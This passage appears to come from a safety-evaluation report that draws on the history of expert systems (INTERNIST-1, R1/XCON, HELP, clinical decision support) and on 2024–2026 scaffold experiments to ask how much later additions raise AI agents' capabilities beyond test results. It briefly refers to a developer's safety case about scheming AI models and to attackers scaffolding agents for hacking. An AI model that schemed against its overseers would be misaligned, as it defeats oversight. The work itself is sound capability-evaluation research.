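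More profiles would not have fixed the engine, which missed 18 diagnoses that were all in the knowledge base. Its most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Low potassium helps bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Once the program had explained the finding, it stopped considering that finding, and it could not undo a diagnosis when contradictory evidence arrived.

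The program also had no representation of time, so users entered everything that had happened to a patient as a single list. It could not reason about anatomy. In one case, it could not tell whether a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver was pressing on the stomach, and wrongly diagnosed liver cancer. It also counted related findings twice. For example, patients with high levels of a bile pigment in the blood usually have it in their urine too, but the program added points for both.

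Miller and colleagues thought repairing these faults would require reorganising the knowledge base around the intermediate states that connect diseases to symptoms. They planned to do this in a successor called CADUCEUS.

### From INTERNIST-1 to QMR

The system that reached doctors was Quick Medical Reference (QMR). It used the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base, which the team continued to expand, but it ran on a personal computer and left the doctor in charge. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook to look up everything in a disease profile, ask which diseases might account for two findings together, or enter a whole case and ask for a list of possible diagnoses.

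In 1990, Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie argued that developers should stop designing diagnostic programs as a "Greek oracle", to which a doctor hands over the facts and then waits for an answer. They objected that doctors know far more about their patients than they can enter into a computer. They wanted programs that help with the parts of diagnosis doctors find difficult and let doctors ignore bad suggestions.

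This was an argument for giving the program a narrower job. INTERNIST-1 had to decide on its own whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, but a doctor using QMR could settle that question and ask the program about something else. The new interface made the old weaknesses less harmful without removing them. It also made the knowledge base useful for tasks the 1982 test had not covered, such as looking up the rarer signs of a disease.

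It is harder to say whether QMR was better at diagnosis than its predecessor, INTERNIST-1. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) tested QMR and three other commercial programs on 105 difficult cases from actual patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote the cases, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. No program scored best on every measure. INTERNIST-1 was not among the four, and the cases and scoring differed from those of its 1982 evaluation, so comparing the two results cannot show what the rebuilding achieved. Tests of a program alone also don't show how much it helps its users, which later trials with doctors examined.

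### R1 and the exceptions

The effects of additions are easiest to follow in R1, because its developers kept count of its rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were unique. A typical system had about 90 components. Before anyone could build one, a technical editor had to check that the parts would work together, add anything missing and draw diagrams of where everything went. Digital had tried several times to automate this work and failed.

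*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 account of the project he led at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how R1 took over the work. Its engine repeatedly compares all the rules with the configuration so far and applies one that fits. For example, when a cabinet has room for a power supply that its components need but none is available, one rule finds a power supply of the right voltage and adds it to the order. If two rules fit and one is a special case of the other, the engine picks the special case.

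The first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. When McDermott demonstrated it to about 60 people at Digital in April 1979, it could configure simple orders. Nobody there was convinced he could extend it to really complex ones.

He did so in five months. He ran R1 on real orders, showed the results to experts and wrote new rules whenever they found a mistake. The experts could often spot an exception only when they saw the program get it wrong. By the end of September, R1 had about 750 rules and descriptions of all 420 supported components, up from fewer than 100. The special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The improvement came almost entirely from new knowledge, since the engine and the job had not changed.

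In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output and found 12 mistakes, only two of which were at the level of detail that human configurers normally worked out. Unlike in the tests of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, the team changed the system during the test, correcting faults after each group of ten orders and rerunning the failed orders with the next group. This was a good way to improve R1, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of any one version.

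The experts were impressed, and Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980. Many people there expected that it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

That figure overstates R1's errors. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, and two of these were mistakes in the data typed into R1 and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If the other three groups made up three-fifths of the reports, R1's own rules or component data were at fault in about 24% of orders. The validation test had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, the same rate. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the test was a reasonable guide and that people had expected too much improvement too soon. McDermott later thought that R1 had still encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible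 orders.

### A wider job for R1

In 1980, McDermott's team rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language. The new program had about 500 rules instead of 750, yet it could do slightly more. The team had replaced groups of overlapping rules with general ones, and the new language made other rules unnecessary. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of a program's skill, although it is a useful record of what people added.

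By December, R1 had grown again, to about 850 rules. McDermott gives approximate figures for the 350 new ones. About 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 or so gave R1 abilities that nobody had asked for at the start:

- About 50 rules let R1 deal with incomplete orders in a second way. It had always added the missing parts, but the factory wanted to assemble what it could while someone contacted the customer. This affected about a fifth of all orders, and the change took less than one person-month.
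- About 100 rules let R1 follow special instructions for customers who bought many nearly identical systems.
- About 100 rules let it plan where cabinets should stand in a customer's room.

R1 had lacked floor planning partly because the factories did not have the size or shape of the customer's room. It assumed a room of unlimited length and put everything in a straight line, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. Floor planning became worth adding when Digital planned to use R1 in its sales offices, where staff could supply the room's details. A test of R1 in a factory would have shown correctly that it could not plan a room, but would not have shown how close it was to being able to do so.

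Digital also tried to make R1 faster. When it moved the program to a different computer in August 1980, the average processing time per order rose from about 5 minutes to 15. A faster version of the engine, still unfinished in 1981, was expected to cut this to about 1.5 minutes. The change would not let R1 configure any new kind of order, but speed could determine whether people used the program.

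Separate programs extended what R1 could do. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes two programs that Digital developed around R1, which the company renamed XCON. XSEL helped sales staff choose components to suit a customer's needs, then sent the order and any special requirements to XCON. XSITE helped prepare the customer's building for the new computer.

XCON needed a list of parts to start from, which Neumann points out is much easier to work from than a description of what the customer wants the computer to do. With XSEL added, the two systems together could start from the customer's needs, even if XCON was no better at configuration than before. A test of XCON alone would have missed this new ability.

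The range of products also grew. In 1984, McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital reviewed the program's first four years of use. The later figures below come from their review, as reported by KubeDojo.

| Date | Rules | What R1 could configure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Simple orders for the VAX-11/780 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | More complex VAX-11/780 orders | McDermott |
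| June 1980 | 500 | The same computer, after the rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | VAX-11/780 and VAX-11/750 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | Also the VAX-11/730 and PDP-11/23+ | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All Digital systems sold in significant volume | KubeDojo |

At their first meeting in 1978, McDermott and Digital almost chose the PDP-11 computers as the starting point instead of the VAX-11/780. The PDP-11s had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules about how to combine them. McDermott thought that if the team had begun there, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. The company might then have concluded that expert systems could not configure PDP-11s, even though by the end of 1983 an expert system was configuring all the PDP-11s that sold in large numbers.

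### The work of keeping XCON current

None of the added tools let XCON keep itself up to date. Digital kept introducing products, and the program could not configure a component correctly until someone had described it and written any rules it needed. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system without regular updates would soon be obsolete.

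Digital planned for a group of 12 people to look after R1 in its first year. Most of the engineers had no training in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage the program themselves. The company later set up a training programme for this work, consisting of a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

XCON became harder to change as people added rules, though it still performed satisfactorily. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, more than four times as many as R1 contained when it passed its validation test.

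Neumann's explanation is that the engine picks whichever rule fits, which works well when the order of the steps does not matter. In XCON the order often did matter, and over the years programmers had used various tricks to force the rules to run in the right sequence. Some rules also served more than one purpose, so a programmer changing one could not be sure what else it was for.

In 1981, McDermott described one of R1's strengths as his team's ability to add features nobody had planned for, with almost no change to the existing rules. That was true when the program had 850 rules, but a few years later the accumulated additions had become a problem. In response, Digital developed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. RIME groups rules by subtask and provides standard methods for each subtask, such as proposing several options, eliminating the unsuitable ones, applying one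 and then reviewing the result. Programmers would still have to write and revise the rules, but they would no longer need tricks to make the rules run in order.

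## What happened when decision-support systems were joined to records and daily work?

XCON did most of its job by itself, so better rules led fairly directly to better orders. A decision-support system advises someone, such as a doctor, who makes the decision. It can become more or less useful without any change to its method, depending on what information it receives, when its advice arrives and whether anyone acts on it. Hospitals changed all of these over several decades and often measured the effects.

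### The abdominal-pain program leaves Leeds

In 1971, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds tested a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives, to combine how common each disease was with how often patients with that disease had particular findings. Of the patients tested, 49% turned out to have pain with no apparent cause, and 28% had appendicitis. Suppose that one kind of tenderness occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those whose pain has no apparent cause. The weights are then 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098 for pain with no apparent cause, so a patient with this tenderness is twice as likely to have appendicitis as pain with no apparent cause.

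The researchers ran the program on 304 patients over eleven months. Its top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of them, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. But the circumstances favoured the program, because over 95% of the patients had one of the seven conditions it covered, and the findings came from registrars, who are fairly experienced hospital doctors.

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) took the program to eight hospitals. It ran on small desktop computers and compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. The doctors using it were more junior than the Leeds registrars. The program's accuracy was only 68.2%, and still only a little over 70% after adding the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter.

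The doctors nevertheless got much better at diagnosis. In the year or so before the program arrived, the first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time. Over the next two years, this rose to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

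In four of the hospitals, the researchers tried to separate the effects of the changes they had introduced. They gave some doctors only a structured paper form for recording symptoms, and accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With the form and the computer, it reached 64.8%. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. More than half of the improvement from 45.7% to 64.8% therefore came with the paper form, and a test of the program alone would have missed it.

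The trial mostly compared one period with another, so other changes may have contributed to the gain. People often work more carefully when they know someone is studying them, although Adams and colleagues staggered the changes in those four hospitals to allow for this. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients with no initial diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Some of the gain must therefore have come from doctors writing down a diagnosis where they would previously have left a blank.

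A later test was much less encouraging. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tried the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it 48–59% accurate. An amended version was 56–62% accurate, while the hospitals' doctors were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Sutton compared the program with doctors, while Adams and colleagues measured doctors who had the program and the forms. The Scottish doctors also had less to gain, since they were already about as accurate as the doctors in the earlier trial became. But Sutton's result makes it harder to credit the program's calculations for the improvement, because a program that is wrong more often than its users can help them only if it tends to be right about the cases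 they get wrong.

### How HELP gave advice unasked

Doctors had to fill in a form and consult the Leeds program, whereas researchers at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City built a system that could give advice unprompted. Gardner, Pryor and Warner (1999), in *The HELP Hospital Information System*, trace the idea to an incident in the intensive care unit for heart surgery. The computer had turned on a yellow warning light for one patient, but the nurse could not tell what the measurements meant. Warner went through them with two surgeons, who realised that the patient was bleeding around the heart and needed another operation. The computer already had the relevant data, so the team decided to write rules to detect such a pattern the next time.

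The resulting system, HELP, brought laboratory results, prescriptions and readings from bedside equipment into one record. Whenever a new item arrived, HELP checked the rules that used it. *Decision Support in Medicine* (Haug, Gardner and colleagues, 1994) lists some of these rules. HELP normally gave a warning when a patient's potassium fell below 2.7 units, but it used a threshold of 3.3 if the patient was taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. This rule is very simple, but a program needs both laboratory results and prescriptions to apply it.

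Access to the whole record also made HELP good at detecting harm from drugs. Staff reported nine adverse drug events by the usual methods. Over the same period, the hospital used HELP to find and verify 731, according to Gardner and colleagues.

How HELP delivered its advice also mattered. A doctor might look at results only twice a day, so a dangerous one could go unread for hours. Haug and colleagues describe two ways of drawing attention to it. In one ward, the researchers installed a yellow light that flashed until someone acknowledged the alert. Nurses preferred the other, less intrusive method, which showed the alert when anyone opened that patient's results.

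After the alerts began, the share of patients who received appropriate treatment rose from 50.8% to 62.5%. Almost all of the improvement was in patients with abnormal sodium, potassium or glucose. The share barely changed for metabolic acidosis, in which the blood becomes too acidic. Earlier work suggested that alerts made no difference in intensive care, perhaps because staff there already watch results closely, so the study left those units out.

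The biggest change came from moving an antibiotic reminder from patients' charts to the surgical schedule. Many surgical patients need an antibiotic in the two hours before the operation, to prevent infection. In 1985, 40% of the patients who needed one received it in that period. In 1986, HELP began to produce reminder stickers for patients' charts, and the figure rose to 58%. The hospital later moved the reminders to the schedule, and Gardner and colleagues report that by 1994, 99.1% of patients were receiving the antibiotic as recommended. The medical advice seems to have stayed much the same, but it now reached the people preparing the operation. Other habits may also have changed over those eight years. Still, anyone who had taken the 1986 result as the limit of what reminders could do would have greatly underestimated them.

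It is less clear how much the reminders improved patients' health. Infections after surgery fell from 1.8% to 0.9% between 1985 and 1986, which Haug and colleagues attribute to the better timing. But infections became rarer whether patients got the antibiotic early, on time, late or not at all. If the infection rate for each of these groups had stayed at its 1985 level, the change in timing would have lowered the overall rate only to about 1.4%, less than half the actual fall. This estimate is rough because there were 28 infections in one period and 16 in the other.

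The team later built a more ambitious program that recommended a drug and dose for each patient. Evans (1998), in *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents*, compared the 545 patients admitted to a 12-bed intensive care unit in the program's first year with the 1,136 admitted in the two years before. The published counts cover periods of different length, so rates are easier to compare:

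| Per 100 patients admitted | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for drugs the patient was allergic to | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Excessive doses | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Antibiotics that did not suit the infection | 18.1 | 2.2 |
| Adverse events from these drugs | 2.5 | 0.7 |

These are large improvements in prescribing. Doctors overrode the program about half the time. Patients whose doctors always followed its advice left hospital sooner, after 10.0 days on average, compared with 16.7 days when doctors sometimes rejected it. But doctors may have been more willing to follow the program when a patient's illness was simple. Relias Media's *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Anti-Infective*, a commentary on the study, notes that the average stay across all patients hardly changed, and that 22% of patients died in each period.

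HELP could follow up on some of the advice that doctors ignored. Evans told Relias Media, in *Making clinical decisions on facts, not 'feelings'*, that the system alerted a pharmacist or quality coordinator if a doctor kept a patient on antibiotics for no apparent reason. On a typical day, staff had to review five or six patients' charts instead of hundreds.

### Doctors with a program to consult

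HELP's developers worked in the hospital that used it, so they could adjust it until it suited the staff. QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-1, had to work for doctors who had never met its developers. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested QMR and a similar program, ILIAD, at three medical centres that had not helped to develop either one. The 216 participants were experienced physicians, residents and final-year students. After some training, each worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses before and after consulting one of the programs.

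The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of the lists before participants consulted a program and 45.4% afterwards. Participants added the correct diagnosis after using the program in 12% of cases but dropped it in 6%. Students gained the most. QMR helped more than ILIAD, even though it covered only 623 diseases to ILIAD's 920. Part of the gain may have come from thinking about each case twice, because no group reconsidered the cases without a program.

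A diagnostic program can reach the right diagnosis and still make some of its users less accurate. The same could happen when evaluators measure how much an AI system improves volunteers' performance. The volunteers' average score could rise by six points even if the system helped some of them a great deal and misled others.

### What the trials found on average

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 trials of clinical decision support run by September 2004. A system counted as successful if it improved at least half of the outcomes that a trial measured. By this standard, systems improved doctors' work in 62 of the 97 trials that assessed it. Reminders succeeded in 16 of 21 trials, but diagnostic systems in only 4 of 10. Only 7 of the 52 trials that measured patients' health found an improvement.

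The timing of advice seemed to matter in these trials, as it had at LDS Hospital. Systems that prompted doctors automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that doctors had to start themselves. These figures come from different trials, and the automatic systems may also have had easier tasks. Only 13% of the trials examined how a system fitted into the working day, and more than half of the systems in those trials took users more time and effort than paper.

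Garg and colleagues also found that systems succeeded in 74% of trials whose authors included the developers, and in 28% of other trials. Developers may have chosen favourable measures or been less willing to publish failures. But they also understood their systems and could train users and fix problems quickly. If that support explains the higher success rate, the benefit was real, but a hospital that only bought the software could not expect the same result.

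In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials, covering 1.2 million patients, of systems built into the records that doctors used every day. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported health measures such as controlled blood pressure, the median gain was only 0.3 points.

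Results varied widely around that average. In the top quarter of trials, the improvement in care ranged from 10 to 62 points. Systems did 4.4 points better if doctors could carry out the recommendation from inside the alert, for example by placing an order, and 4.8 points better if doctors had to give a reason for rejecting the advice. But when Kwan and colleagues combined the strongest predictors in one model, the model explained almost none of the variation, so they could not say what would make a new system highly successful.

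Part of the problem is that doctors ignore much of the advice. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, summarised by Healthcare Economist, found that the average uptake of decision support was 34.2%. Uptake was higher when developers had checked the quality of the patient data beforehand or had dealt with other obstacles to following the advice. Only about one in eight otherwise suitable studies reported uptake.

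### Additions that did not help

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that a radiologist can look at them again. According to *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium*, researchers at the University of Chicago found in 1990 that such software could help doctors spot tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. American regulators approved a commercial product in 1998.

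A reading test in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows why such software looked promising. Nineteen radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after an apparently clear screening. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. But they also recalled healthy women for further tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

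About a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, whereas cancer is rare in ordinary screening. If five women in every thousand had it, then for every 2,000 women screened, the same changes would mean one extra cancer found and about 140 extra women recalled unnecessarily. The real figures would differ because the researchers chose unusually difficult cancers, but the example shows how unnecessary recalls in a clinic can outweigh the benefit of an improvement measured in a test.

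In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared several hundred thousand American screening mammograms that radiologists had read with or without computer-aided detection software. Radiologists found about four cancers per thousand screenings either way. Those who read some mammograms with the software and some without caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it. The study was not randomised, so it cannot show why. Some radiologists may have paid less attention to areas the software had not marked.

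Computerised ordering created problems that were easier to trace. Hospitals introduced it partly to prevent mistakes caused by bad handwriting and lost paper. In a 2005 study, Ross Koppel and colleagues described 22 ways in which one such system, at an American teaching hospital, made medication errors more likely. For example, the screen showed the drug quantities that the pharmacy kept in stock, and some doctors took these as a guide to the normal dose. The system also spread a patient's prescriptions across many screens, so a doctor could easily miss one. Testing the software without its users would have revealed few of these problems. Koppel's team relied mostly on surveys, interviews and observation, and did not measure how many patients came to harm.

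### What the history supports

Together with MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and R1, these cases support the modest claim that people often changed what a deployed system could do by changing what surrounded its core method. The effect was sometimes large, as when R1 gained new rules or LDS Hospital moved its antibiotic reminders. More often it was small, and occasionally the changes made things worse.

The early tests also misjudged later performance, and most of the documented errors were overestimates. The abdominal-pain program did far worse outside Leeds, and the benefit of mammography software disappeared in practice. Overestimates are less worrying for an inability argument, which fails when a system turns out to be more capable than it looked in testing. The clearest underestimates are the 1986 result for antibiotic reminders and the doubts at Digital about whether R1 could ever handle complex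 orders.

An inability argument depends on the best system that anyone builds, so I would put less weight on the averages, though someone could reasonably conclude from them that later additions usually disappoint and that AI developers have little to fear from them. The typical gain of 5.8 points should matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy decision support, but a developer deciding whether a dangerous skill is out of reach should care more about the trials with gains of 10 to 62 points, especially since nobody could identify those trials in advance.

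### How far it applies to AI agents

The older programs were narrow. HELP could warn about digoxin and potassium only because someone had written a rule about them, and a new source of data was useless to it until someone wrote rules for that data. A language model can often use a new database or tool from a short description, so one addition can improve its performance on many tasks, including some that nobody tested. In this respect, experience with these medical programs probably understates what additions can do for AI agents.

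Similar additions might help AI agents less than they helped hospital programs. The hospital programs often lacked something that people could supply fairly easily, such as a laboratory result or a reminder in the right place. If an AI agent fails because its model cannot reason well enough about a problem, more data and better timing may not help much. Whether the hospital history is a good guide to an AI agent therefore depends partly on why the agent failed its test.

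Additions also spread much faster now. LDS Hospital began using HELP in 1972, but the next hospital in its group did not install it until 1989. By April 1998, nine of the group's hospitals had the system, and three of those still lacked the alerts. Each hospital needed terminals, connections to its laboratory and staff to enter data. Programmers can copy a published scaffold the day it appears and use it with any model they can access. Google DeepMind expected its scheming case to hold for about four months, which would have been very cautious for a system like HELP but may not be for an AI agent.

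Differences between users are harder to weigh. Doctors were often too busy to consult a program, and they rejected much of its advice, sometimes for good reasons. Their reluctance was one of the main limits on what decision support achieved. An attacker who has chosen to use an AI agent does not share it, and an agent working alone does not need to persuade anyone.

But hospitals also gave these programs a lot of help. They opened their records, trained their staff and followed patients until they knew the final diagnosis, which let developers find and correct mistakes. Someone attacking a power company's network gets no such help from the company. The attacker has to discover how the network is arranged, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Attackers can still practise on copies of common software, where they quickly learn whether an attack works. Feedback is much slower and more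 dangerous to get for someone trying to make a biological weapon, so I expect scaffolds for that purpose to improve more slowly than those for hacking.

The Leeds paper forms raised junior doctors' accuracy by 11 points without a computer. Good written instructions might similarly help a non-expert get much more from an AI system, even if the system and its scaffold stayed the same. Evaluators who gave volunteers only a chat window and a short introduction could miss this effect.

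The well-documented cases are not a fair sample. Researchers wrote a lot about MYCIN, R1 and HELP because those systems worked well enough to be worth studying for years. People who built additions that failed had less reason to write about them. Even the large reviews cover only systems that reached a controlled trial, and in 72% of the trials that Garg and colleagues reviewed, the developers were among the authors. We therefore cannot use this history to estimate how often additions succeed, or to calculate a yearly rate of improvement that a developer could use to set a safety margin. Estimating these for AI agents requires experiments that keep the model the same and change only the scaffold.

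## How much does a better scaffold add to the same AI model?

If the original scaffold was already good, switching to another one usually changes an AI agent's score by less than ten percentage points. If the original lacked something important, such as a reliable way to submit finished work, the gain can be 20 to 50 points. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published in 2026 in which researchers changed only the scaffold. Nearly all of them tested ordinary work, such as fixing software, rather than dangerous skills.

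### METR's early experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR reported an experiment that separated the effect of a developer's training from the effect of a scaffold. The 195 tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering questions that needed some research. METR's simplest scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python programs.

With this scaffold, GPT-4 scored 5% straight after pre-training. A June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 30%. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing the web, editing files and viewing images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and ran the one a second model rated highest. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

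METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once a developer has trained the model well for this kind of work. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had left out many obvious techniques and lacked full access to the model's weights. It had also spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the version that scored 5%, so the benefit of OpenAI's training may look larger than it was.

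Two other scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simplest scaffold did. Evaluators who had picked either of the two would have underestimated what the model could do.

### Studies that found large gaps

Models have improved a lot since then, and developers now train them to work as agents. They still perform far better with some scaffolds than with others.

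*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to take several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it writes a complete plan, then carries it out in a fresh conversation. In the third, the same model plays three roles: one plans, one acts, and one reviews the progress and can ask for changes.

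Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. This 28-point gap leaves out failed runs, and it shrinks to 14 points if they are counted as wrong answers. Of the 6,255 runs Starace planned, 5,907 finished. Most of the failures came from a fault in Anthropic's software, which mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 14-point figure is probably too low, because a crash is little evidence of what the model could do. The 28-point figure may be too high, because the fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, and questions that require this may be harder than average.

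ReAct also gave the model different tools, with a web browser to operate instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus improved by about the same amount with either of the other two scaffolds, but those shared the same tools and both made the model plan, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the tools or the planning helped. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. People normally leave it on for hard questions, and it may have some of the same benefits as a planning step.

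The other models benefited less predictably. The gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for GPT-5.5.

Software tasks can produce gaps of a similar size. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 real software problems, running each scaffold three times with each of three models. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the best scaffold solved 62.8% of the problems and the worst solved 38.5%. With the other two models, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gap was about 10 percentage points.

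Zheng and colleagues found an even larger difference when they changed how they connected one of these scaffolds, OpenClaw, to the test. At first the model had to write its solution as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. GLM 5.1 scored 19.3%, because 69% of its patches had faults that stopped the marking software from applying them. The researchers then let the model edit the files directly and had their own software record the changes, and the score rose to 71.2%. The model's programming ability had not changed, so anyone who saw only the first score and did not look into the failures would have greatly underestimated it.

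*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 tasks from a broader range of work, including business operations and data management, and gave partial credit for incomplete work. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, a fairly small model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose, a difference of 39.2 points.

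Part of the gap arose because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that OpenCode has and Goose lacks. Other models used Goose's command line to read text files, but Qwen often failed to switch. This can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen called missing tools on only 33 of the 261 tasks that Yao and colleagues inspected. In other cases, Qwen reached the right decisions in Goose but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote the required files.

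### Studies that found small gaps

In February 2026, METR checked whether it was underestimating models by testing them with its general-purpose scaffolds. Many people suspected this because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. METR compared its scaffolds with these products by time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

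The companies' products did no better. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly an even split. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with METR's scaffold Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. METR also gave Opus four times as many tokens with Claude Code, in case the token limit had held it back, and the result barely changed.

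METR's explanation is that companies design these products for people who check the work during the task, whereas its tests make the agent work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR had also refined its own scaffolds over several years, so the comparison was between good scaffolds.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. One model scored between 48% and 50% depending on the scaffold, and the other between 38% and 46%. With so few tasks, most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

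Arjmandi (2026) wrote private tests for *Harness or Model?* to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. On 80 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% with a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% with the neutral one. Neither company's scaffold had a clear advantage on average.

### How much of the gap is chance?

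An agent often succeeds at a task in one run and fails in the next, even when nothing has changed. If a study runs each scaffold only once, one may therefore look better by luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same agents and used the difference between runs as a baseline for comparing scaffolds.

Researchers tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that has one tool, for running commands, and no way to shorten a long conversation. On the 45 hardest tasks in a well-known set of software problems, rerunning the same model with the same scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

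Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks from the same set. For eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds, Liu and Han could rule out a true gap of more than 5 points. One result shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. When Liu and Han repeated it, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant on its own but not when both runs were combined.

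| Study | Tasks | Scaffolds | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 139 assistant questions | 3 | 3–28 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 software problems | 7 | 10–24 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 274 general tasks | 7 | 5–39 points |
| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks | 3 | 2–8 points |
| Arjmandi | 80 programming tasks | 2 | About 1 point |
| Liu and Han | 445 software problems | 3 | 2–9 points |

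The ranges show how much the gap varied between models. Chance is very unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs of 350 tasks, and a 39-point gap on 274 tasks is far larger than the difference a second run would produce. Chance is a bigger concern for the smaller gaps that Yao and colleagues found, because they ran each combination only once. Studies with seven scaffolds will also tend to find larger gaps than studies with two or three, because they are more likely to include a very good or very bad one.

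### Good and bad starting points

The quality of the worse scaffold explains much of the disagreement. Most of the largest gaps involve a scaffold that hindered the model, for example by making it write patches by hand or by leaving out an expected tool. METR and Arjmandi compared scaffolds that already worked well and found little difference.

GPT-5's results show that a scaffold's measured benefit depends on which scaffold it is compared with. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5 scores 49.6% with Codex and 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). METR found no benefit from using Codex with GPT-5 instead of Triframe, which generates and rates several possible actions before every step. The leaderboard is weaker evidence than an experiment because different teams submit the results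 and may have used different settings.

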